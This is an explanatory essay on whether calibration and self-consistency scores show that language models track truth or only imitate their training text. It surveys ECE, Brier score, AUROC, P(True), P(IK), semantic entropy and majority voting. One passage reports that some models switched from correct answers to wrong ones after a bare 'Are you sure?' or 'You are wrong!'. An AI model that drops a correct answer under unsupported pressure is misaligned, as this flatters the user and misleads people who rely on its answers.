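# Whether calibration and self-consistency distinguish truth-tracking from imitation of training text in language models

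## Calibration, consistency and the two hypotheses they are meant to separate

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Language models also write fluent falsehoods, so researchers want to know when to trust an answer, and two kinds of measurement have become standard. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model has 70% confidence in each of a set of answers, 70% of them are correct. Self-consistency is agreement among a model's answers to the same question asked again, a reworded version of it, or a logically related question.

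A good score for calibration or consistency has at least two possible explanations. The model may be tracking the facts, or it may only be reproducing what its training text tends to say. Developers train language models to predict text, and a great deal of text is true, so a model that only reproduced it would also be right much of the time. It might also repeat itself very reliably. It therefore isn't obvious that we can tell from the score which explanation is correct.

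### What a base model learns

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training on instructions, human preferences or rewards then turns it into an assistant. The question of whether the model tracks truth or imitates its training text first arises with pretraining.

At each position in a training passage the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training algorithm compares these with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters so that this token becomes more probable. The quantity that the algorithm drives down is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

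$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text, $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution, and the average runs over passages $x$ from the training text. The loss is smallest when $\hat{p}$ equals $p$.

Suppose 70% of the training passages that answer a question give the right answer, 30% give the same wrong answer, and nothing in the surrounding text indicates which answer a passage will give. A model that assigns probability 0.7 to the right answer and 0.3 to the wrong one has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to the wrong one has an average loss of 1.39. The training objective therefore favors the first model, even though the second assigns more probability to the right answer.

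The formula therefore has no term for truth, though the training text may well contain true statements. Kalai and colleagues note that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may copy, but that large models seldom err on facts the text mentions often, such as Einstein's birthday. One would expect a correct answer about that birthday both from a model that follows the facts and from one that follows the text.

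Their analysis also links calibration to the loss. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss, so training should already have removed most of the error. But this is calibration with respect to the training text, which their proofs assume contains no errors. If the text does contain errors, a model that matches it may not match the facts.

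### Truth-tracking

The phrase "tracks the truth" comes from epistemology. In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1988) proposed two conditions for a true belief to count as knowledge: the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. The second condition adds a requirement even when the belief is already true, because it also covers situations slightly different from the actual one.

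Two cases that Nozick discusses show how a true belief can fail the conditions. In the first, Henry looks at a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies and believes that it is a barn. He would have believed the same thing if it had been a copy, so his belief fails the condition about falsity. In the second, an assassin kills a dictator, and the newspapers all report the killing but later falsely deny it. One reader happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. If he had seen them, he would have believed them like everybody else, so his belief fails the condition about truth. Similarly, a language model trained only on the first editions would be right only because of which editions went into its corpus.

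The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states the falsity condition relative to a method: if the claim were false, the person would not believe it by that method. Specifying the method matters for language models because the same model may recall the answer to a sum it has seen many times and calculate the answer to one it has never seen.

To apply this to a model, one can replace "belief" with "answer" and leave open whether models believe anything. A harder problem is that on well-documented facts, a model that only imitates its training text also seems to track the truth, because the text is reliable. If Lyon were the capital of France, the text would say so, and a model trained on it would answer "Lyon". A usable test therefore needs cases where common text is wrong or doesn't cover the question. The testable definition is then that a model tracks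 the truth when its answers depend on the facts, so that they would be right even in those cases.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses the term in a weaker sense, for "patterned support for representational success". This support depends on whether, and how, an error could be detected and change the output. For example, a calibrated assay with logs and reference standards can produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", and so can a text-only model, because such numbers fit the genre. The sentence's truth doesn't depend on which of them produced it, but only the assay has a way to reveal a mistake about this sample. Such support comes in degrees, and it belongs to the model together with any tools, records and reviewers in use. A text-only model can inherit some of it from corrections that earlier writers made, but changes in the facts after training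 can't affect its answers.

People who disagree about whether language models track the truth may just mean different things by the phrase. A model could easily have some systematic support for its answers about geography and still be wrong wherever the usual sources are wrong.

### Distributional mimicry

The rival hypothesis, distributional mimicry (imitation for short), is that a model gives answers in the same proportions as they appear in its training text, whether or not they are true. Nobody can measure those proportions across a commercial model's whole corpus, but an experimenter can set them in a small artificial corpus.

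Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears twice, once with a correct derivation and once with an error. He trained small models on the corpus from scratch and then measured

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

where the sum runs over every wrong completion that the error generator could have produced. A perfect mimic scores exactly 0.5. When the errors were random, Krestnikov's largest model in this experiment (86 million parameters) scored 0.59, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the correct answer. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 0.435 and 0.488. He attributes the shortfall below 0.5 to the length of the completions and not to a liking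 for the false rule.

Summing the probabilities of the wrong answers matters because a mimic can pass the more common test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. If the errors can take ten forms, a mimic gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one. The correct answer then scores higher in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. The same 86-million-parameter model scored 87.4% on the pairwise test.

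This is a single-author preprint about tiny models and synthetic mathematics, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to current systems. It does show that the two hypotheses don't exhaust the possibilities. The largest model departed from the training frequencies, so it was not a pure mimic. But it favoured correct answers over disorderly errors and not over the orderly ones, which is hardly what truth-tracking would predict. (One narrower false rule, tested separately, did lose ground to the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no full explanation of why.)

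### Three ways to read confidence

Measuring calibration requires a number for the model's confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the three ways researchers get one.

Researchers can use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" serves as the model's confidence in option B. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own proposed answer is correct.

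They can draw repeated samples. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 responses to each question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The most common meaning is the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence: 35 out of 50 makes 70%. (Semantic entropy, a related measure, summarises how widely the meanings spread.)

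Or they can ask the model to state a number.

Stated confidence and token confidence can differ for the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares the two on identical answers and warns that a token score need not be a probability of correctness. A base model's token probability is primarily an estimate of what text comes next. The dispute is almost entirely about whether we are justified in also treating it as an estimate of what is true.

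### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration using the statistician Dawid's comparison with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, researchers group answers by similar confidence and measure each group's accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and a curve below the diagonal means the model is overconfident.

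Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. In the notation of *CALIBER* (2026),

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is a group (or bin) of answers, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Researchers choose the bins differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* has ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions into each of ten, so ECE figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

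Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, and people write these keys. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their questions concern correctness "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". Where accepted opinion is mistaken, a model would score well on such a key by agreeing with it.

ECE has a well-known loophole, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes: a model can push it toward zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The Brier score closes the loophole. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $u_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

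$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower values are better. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes the measure as capturing both calibration and sharpness. Sharpness is roughly how far the confidences move from the average toward 0 or 1.

Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Confidence assigned at random gives an expected score of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

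An invented example shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 30% to the other 500, of which 150 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated group with confidence $u$, the Brier score reduces to $u(1-u)$. Model A therefore scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to everything. Model B scores 0.09 on its confident half and 0.21 on the other, which averages to 0.15. Raising Model B's confidences by ten points, to 100% and 40%, would make it miscalibrated without changing which answers it ranks as more likely to be right.

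| | Model A | Model B | Model B, ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Model A's confidence is accurate for the test as a whole but doesn't help a user judge any single answer. The model can produce it from one number, its overall success rate. Only Model B's confidence gives a user a reason to keep some answers and check others, and producing it requires something that varies from question to question. That could be a grasp of which answers are true, or it could be how often, and how unanimously, the training text gives the answer.

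### Three kinds of consistency

Sampling consistency is the agreement among a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Sample-based confidence is the same quantity, so calibration and consistency overlap here. Testing whether this confidence is calibrated means testing whether agreement predicts accuracy.

Paraphrase consistency is agreement among answers to differently worded versions of one question. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a graded version for physics problems. It takes the probability of the correct answer under four renderings of a problem and records the largest drop in log probability from the base rendering. An ideal solver scores zero. The study's threshold of 0.5 means a fall to about 61% of the original probability.

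Logical consistency is agreement with the logical relations between questions. A model that gives a claim 80% should give its negation 20%.

All of these need a baseline, because a fixed preference for one option also produces agreement. If a model picks one of two options 93% of the time whatever the question, two independent answers will match about 87% of the time. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) subtracts the agreement that a model's option preferences alone would produce. Some agreement remained in all 21 combinations of model and scoring rule. Taken alone, this would suggest that the models were doing the task, but the paper's title describes them as "indistinguishable from random".

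### Three readings of a good score

On the optimistic reading, good scores are evidence of truth-tracking. In an early and influential version of this view, Kadavath and colleagues argued that a model must have some knowledge of what it knows if it is well calibrated when asked whether it can answer a given question.

On a deflationary reading, imitation alone would produce the scores. Nakkiran and colleagues don't put it in those terms, but they propose a mechanism that supports this reading. They argue that calibration over the meanings of answers is a by-product of next-token prediction, and that it requires a model to predict the distribution of its own answers but not to know which answer is correct.

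The remaining reading is that the two hypotheses are compatible. If people checked their claims against the world as they wrote the training text, a model may track some facts because it imitates that text well. Reynolds adds the condition that the effects of those checks must survive in the trained model. His counterexample is dense propaganda, which can leave traces in a model as lasting as those left by a literature based on measurement.

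## The case that good scores show a model tracking truth

On the optimistic reading, a model shows signs of tracking truth if its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones over thousands of new questions, since luck can't explain that. The argument is stronger if the separation improves as models become more capable, because we wouldn't expect that from a quirk of one test format. It is stronger still if confidence rises when the model receives good evidence and falls when it receives bad evidence.

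In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues looked for all of this in Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Those models are small and old by current standards, but most later work on the question starts from the measures the study introduced.

### Judging an answer

The study first tested models on multiple-choice questions from large collections such as BIG-Bench and MMLU, which range from logic puzzles to university law. When the prompt labeled the options with letters, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size on almost every task. Calibration also depended a good deal on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out the option in full, and better when the prompt included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) than when it included none (zero-shot).

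A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by weighing the options against each other, without judging whether any of them is true. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and even twenty worked examples didn't help. But the same model did well when given one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. It was well calibrated there except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

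The study then used this format to measure P(True) for the model's own answers to questions on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics and programming. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further, mainly on the short-answer tasks. Without worked examples from the task, however, P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones but was badly calibrated, with nearly every arithmetic answer getting more than 50%.

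More recent models show the same basic effect, though a weaker one than the 2022 results might lead one to expect. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, measured P(True) on three question sets. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and between 0.57 and 0.67 for Ministral-3-3B, a far smaller model with roughly half the accuracy. They also tried more elaborate forms of self-evaluation on five models. The most accurate model didn't have the best AUROC on any of the question sets. (The "none of the above" option did better here than in 2022. When the researchers used its probability only as a sign of doubt about the other options, AUROC improved in eleven of twelve comparisons.)

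The flat AUROC seems to count against the claim that self-evaluation improves with capability, but each model was judging different answers. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. A more capable model therefore has a harder task when it judges its own answers, so its AUROC could stay flat even if its judging improved. Deciding between these explanations would require giving all the models the same answers to judge.

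In small current models, P(True) also needs correcting before it is well calibrated. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.161 for raw P(True) in Llama 3.2-3B, hardly better than the 0.170 for the model's stated confidence. One cause is that models tend to affirm any answer in the prompt. The researchers corrected for this by also computing P(True) for several alternative answers and rescaling the scores relative to one another, which reduced the ECE to 0.065. They chose their four models because each was already better calibrated on the rescaled score than on its stated confidence, so we can't infer from the result how common that advantage is.

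Stated confidence provides some evidence for more capable models. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and had them state a confidence from 1 to 100 after each answer. Their calibration score adds the stated number for a correct answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795. With its 169 correct answers, it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time, so its score is compatible with a confidence that carries no information.

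GPT-5.2's lower total of 8,543 is better evidence. With 133 correct answers, it would have earned only 6,600 by stating a confidence of 100 every time. To reach 8,543, it must have stated confidence that averaged at least 29 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives at least 24 points. So these two models' stated confidence did separate right from wrong to some extent. But both models sometimes abandoned correct answers when the researchers challenged them without giving any evidence. GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 72 questions after the reply "Are you sure?", and Claude did so on 93 after "You are wrong!".

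### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction a model makes from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to produce it. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and scored each against the answer key. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then trained the model, together with a small added output layer, to predict the labels.

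The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC on each task after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task in the table except GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
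| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia gave the model some ability to predict its success at arithmetic and programming, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized which trivia topics it was good at. The transfer was far from complete, and the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated on new tasks. It was mostly underconfident, and on the missing-word task it gave low scores to nearly everything. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), similar predictors for the newer Qwen-14B were trained only on school science questions and also transferred somewhat to other tasks.

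P(IK) also responded to evidence. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used only bare questions. Correct hints for GSM8K problems also raised the score, and it generally rose further when the prompt contained more of the hint. Misleading hints partly fooled the model but gave lower scores than correct ones, and hints for a different problem reduced the score. I expect defenders of the truth-tracking reading to rely on this result, because the score changes with the evidence while the question stays the same.

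P(IK) might still reflect only how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right, which is slight evidence that P(IK) reflects information specific to the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found even less evidence of this. It reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model are about equally good at predicting which questions Qwen will answer correctly, and also at predicting which ones Llama will.

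This weakens the claim that models have special knowledge of themselves, but it does little to weaken the truth-tracking reading. A predictor that can answer a question correctly has a good basis for guessing whether another model will too. But a predictor could do equally well by estimating how widely people have written about the subject.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for such predictions without any special training. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. All of them were overconfident, and most predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models generally had no better AUROC, except within the Claude family, where it seemed to improve. (The researchers switched off the models'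 hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.)

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each task in a series of nine, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Several models made more money as they gained experience, mostly by accepting fewer tasks. Their ability to tell which tasks they could do improved only slightly. A model can therefore become less overconfident without getting much better at separating its successes from its failures.

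### Semantic entropy

A different approach is to sample several answers and see how much they vary. Kadavath and colleagues tried a simple version, hypothesizing that a model's answers vary less when it knows the right one. This worked on trivia, but it worked less well on programming problems as the models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

Semantic entropy deals with a related problem, that one answer can have many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

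1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges entailment. Each new answer joins an existing group if it matches the group's first member, and otherwise starts its own.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups:

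$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $C_i$ is a group. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, a discrete variant uses each group's share of the samples for $P(C_i \mid x)$. The two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model answers the question "Of which country is fado the national music?" ten times. Five answers are "Portugal", three are "It's Portugal" and two are "Fado comes from Portugal". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and all ten mean the same thing, so it is 0. If ten answers about a cancer drug's target instead named three different proteins, split five, three and two, the semantic entropy would be about 1.03. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten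 samples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld accompanying passages because the models made too few errors with them. They scored accuracy on one further answer, sampled with very little randomness. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The advantage held across model families and sizes, although P(True) seemed to improve with size and might catch up in more capable models.

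Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed could produce a different answer. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, such as common misconceptions, as well as falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. The AUROC figures still include every kind of wrong answer, so they probably understate how well the method detects confabulations. Because the method detected so many errors, Farquhar and colleagues suggested that models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than the 2022 study had argued. But the misconceptions they exclude are the cases where one would want to compare truth-tracking with imitation.

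Results on newer models vary widely with the questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, 0.737 on biomedical questions and 0.688 on a medical set where the model gets only 22% right. On the medical set, the probability of the answer's tokens does as well (0.690). *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.595 for semantic entropy on another benchmark, though that comparison is meant to promote a rival method that combines 31 features. The measure needs adapting for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because grouping by meaning tends to fail on long texts. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) therefore applies it only to the final answers.

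### Majority voting

Researchers can also use agreement to choose an answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. They called this method "self-consistency", a narrower use of the term than the one above. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single solution to 74.4% with the most common answer. One version of GPT-3 also gained 17.9 points, but the much smaller UL2-20B gained only 3.2.

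Wang and colleagues gave PaLM a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. PaLM's single solution subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops. Two sampled solutions reached the correct 25 miles, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first locating the second stop at mile 45. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do, since there are many ways to go wrong. In line with this, the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy.

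Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its samples and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. A vote over 40 samples will almost always be right, because the right answer would get 16 votes on average and each wrong one 4. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, the vote will usually be wrong. Voting replaces a random sample with the model's most common answer, so it helps on problems where that answer is correct. The large gains on GSM8K mean that the most common answer was often correct even when many of the model's samples gave other answers.

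Wang and colleagues found that the models assigned nearly the same probabilities to whole solutions whether they were right or wrong, and that weighting the votes by these probabilities made almost no difference to accuracy (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without). How often the solutions reached the same answer was a better guide to whether that answer was right.

Voting helps current models less than it helped earlier ones. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), the gains level off after a few samples and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. Part of this is expected, because a model that already gets nearly every problem right has few errors for voting to correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the original gains to errors that differ from sample to sample, and notes that the benefit shrinks as single answers become more accurate.

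Results on hard questions do more to weaken the link between agreement and truth. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. For the weaker model, which was close to guessing anyway, greater agreement didn't mean greater accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared voting on every problem with an idealized rule that votes only where voting helps. The selective rule did better in all twelve test cases, by 9% to 74%, which could only happen if voting had also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Both studies concern small models on problems they mostly fail, so they don't overturn the 2022 result, but they suggest that agreement is a good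 guide mainly where the model is already fairly competent.

### What could cause the correlation

On ordinary questions, a model's confidence and the agreement among its answers help predict whether those answers are correct. Several independent methods show this across many models, with AUROC mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. The evidence that these predictions improve as models become more capable is much weaker than it looked in 2022.

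None of these experiments was designed to show where the information comes from. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'". The imaginary mimic from the discussion of Krestnikov's experiment gives the correct answer only half of the time and divides the rest among ten errors, yet its correct answer would win nearly every majority vote over 40 samples.

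## The case that imitation of text would produce the same scores

Training on text could make a model well calibrated even if it could not tell which answers are true. A model lowers its loss by matching its confidence to how often the text gives each answer. If the answer key mostly agrees with the text, that confidence will look like knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in detail how this could happen. They prove one step of the argument, support two others with weaker results, and test the conclusion on real models.

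### From lower loss to calibration

The argument uses the sample-based confidence described earlier, with responses grouped into classes by meaning. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its responses, and the model's confidence is the probability of the most probable class.

Suppose that on the questions where a model has 70% confidence, its leading answer matches the answer in the text only 60% of the time. There is then an easy way to lower the loss. For each such question $x$, one multiplies the probability of every response $z$ in the leading class by the same factor, and then rescales so that all the probabilities sum to 1:

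$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau}\,p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ is in the leading class,} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number $\tau$ can depend only on the model's confidence. Setting it to −0.44 lowers a confidence of 70% to 60%. The relative probabilities of the wordings within the leading class stay the same, so only the part of the loss that depends on the split between the leading class and everything else changes. On these questions, that part falls from 0.696 to 0.673.

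The converse also holds. At $\tau = 0$, the slope of the loss equals the model's confidence minus its accuracy on these questions. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in $\tau$, no other value of $\tau$ gives a lower loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would lower its loss. A more general version covers approximately calibrated models.

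"Accuracy" in this theorem means agreement with the answer that follows in the text, so the theorem would hold even if half the text were false.

The theorem also doesn't show that real models reach this state. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, which is a weaker assumption than that the model reaches the lowest possible loss. They make it plausible by comparing language models with image classifiers, which are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of image classifiers often continue training for accuracy after the loss on test data has begun to rise, while developers of language models watch the loss and stop before that happens.

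### The model must foresee its own answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust a whole response at once. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change the probabilities for its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can only do this correctly if it already has some estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris".

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model can make the adjustment with a small extra computation if it has this estimate at every point in the response. They conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A model could meet this condition even on a subject where most of its answers are wrong.

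One can therefore check the condition without an answer key. The researchers took base models of five sizes from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and sampled 50 answers to each of a large set of GSM8K problems. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to give those answers immediately. This resembles the training for P(IK), except that the adapter learns which answers the model gives rather than whether they are right. They tested 15 combinations of model and response style, and those where the adapter came close to the model's own distribution were also well calibrated. The adapter did badly where the model reasoned before answering, since it had to predict the answer without doing the reasoning. It also did badly for the smallest model when that model answered in full sentences.

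### Over 650 evaluations

The main experiment tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (harder, mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set, put five worked examples in each prompt and drew 50 responses per question. Depending on the prompt, the model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought.

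| | Direct answer (phrase or sentence) | Chain of thought (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The results for post-trained models fit the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration once developers train a model on something other than prediction loss. A comparison of three related models makes the point more directly. One was the base model Mistral-7B. Another had further training on example conversations, still with the prediction loss, and stayed fairly well calibrated. The last had additional training on preferences between responses, by a method called direct preference optimization that uses a different kind of loss, and it was significantly miscalibrated. (The preprint blames reinforcement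 learning for the damage, while the conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues refers more broadly to instruction-tuning procedures.)

Chain of thought, by contrast, made base models' leading answers to GSM8K problems more accurate but their confidence less accurate. A model's most common answer was almost always correct, but it often won by only a weak plurality. If 20 of 50 samples agree on the right answer and the rest scatter, the model's confidence is 40%, even though such answers are almost always correct. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they answered immediately, which makes it harder to treat calibration as a sign of truth-tracking.

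Among base models giving direct answers, calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. A small model with little factual knowledge can be calibrated over meanings as long as it gives many different answers to each question it can't answer correctly.

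These results are good evidence for the mechanism, though they would be somewhat stronger if all three effects had been new. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had already reported versions of each. Several steps in the theory also still lack formal definitions and proofs.

### What the answer key has to be like

The theorem covers calibration against the answers in the text, but a test measures calibration against an answer key. A model that matches the text will be calibrated on the test only if the key follows the same distribution as the text. For example, among questions where the model gives its leading answer 70% confidence, that answer must match the key 70% of the time.

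Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly assume that pretraining text is so large and varied that a base model behaves as if it had trained on each test set, even though no base model trains only on GSM8K or trivia questions. A model could be well calibrated on the whole corpus but overconfident about trivia and underconfident about arithmetic, so the model must also be able to recognize which kind of question it faces. This is easy for test sets as different as these four. They don't expect the assumption to hold for questions about common misconceptions.

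Suppose there are 100 questions, and on each of them 70% of the texts give the same leading answer. A pure imitator gives that answer with 70% confidence every time. Its score then depends entirely on how often the leading answer is true:

| Questions on which the leading answer is true | Imitator's confidence | Result | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 70% | Underconfident | 0.25 |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | Calibrated | 0 |
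| 40 of 100 | 70% | Overconfident | 0.30 |

All three rows have the same training text, and therefore the same model and the same answers, so only the facts differ. A good calibration score in the middle row would reflect a property of the texts, namely that answers with a 70% share are true 70% of the time.

Pooling questions can also hide a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an imitator gives the leading answer with 70% confidence on 200 questions, and that answer is true for 95 of the first 100 and 45 of the second 100. The imitator gets 140 of 200 right, so it looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it is badly underconfident on the first half and badly overconfident on the second.

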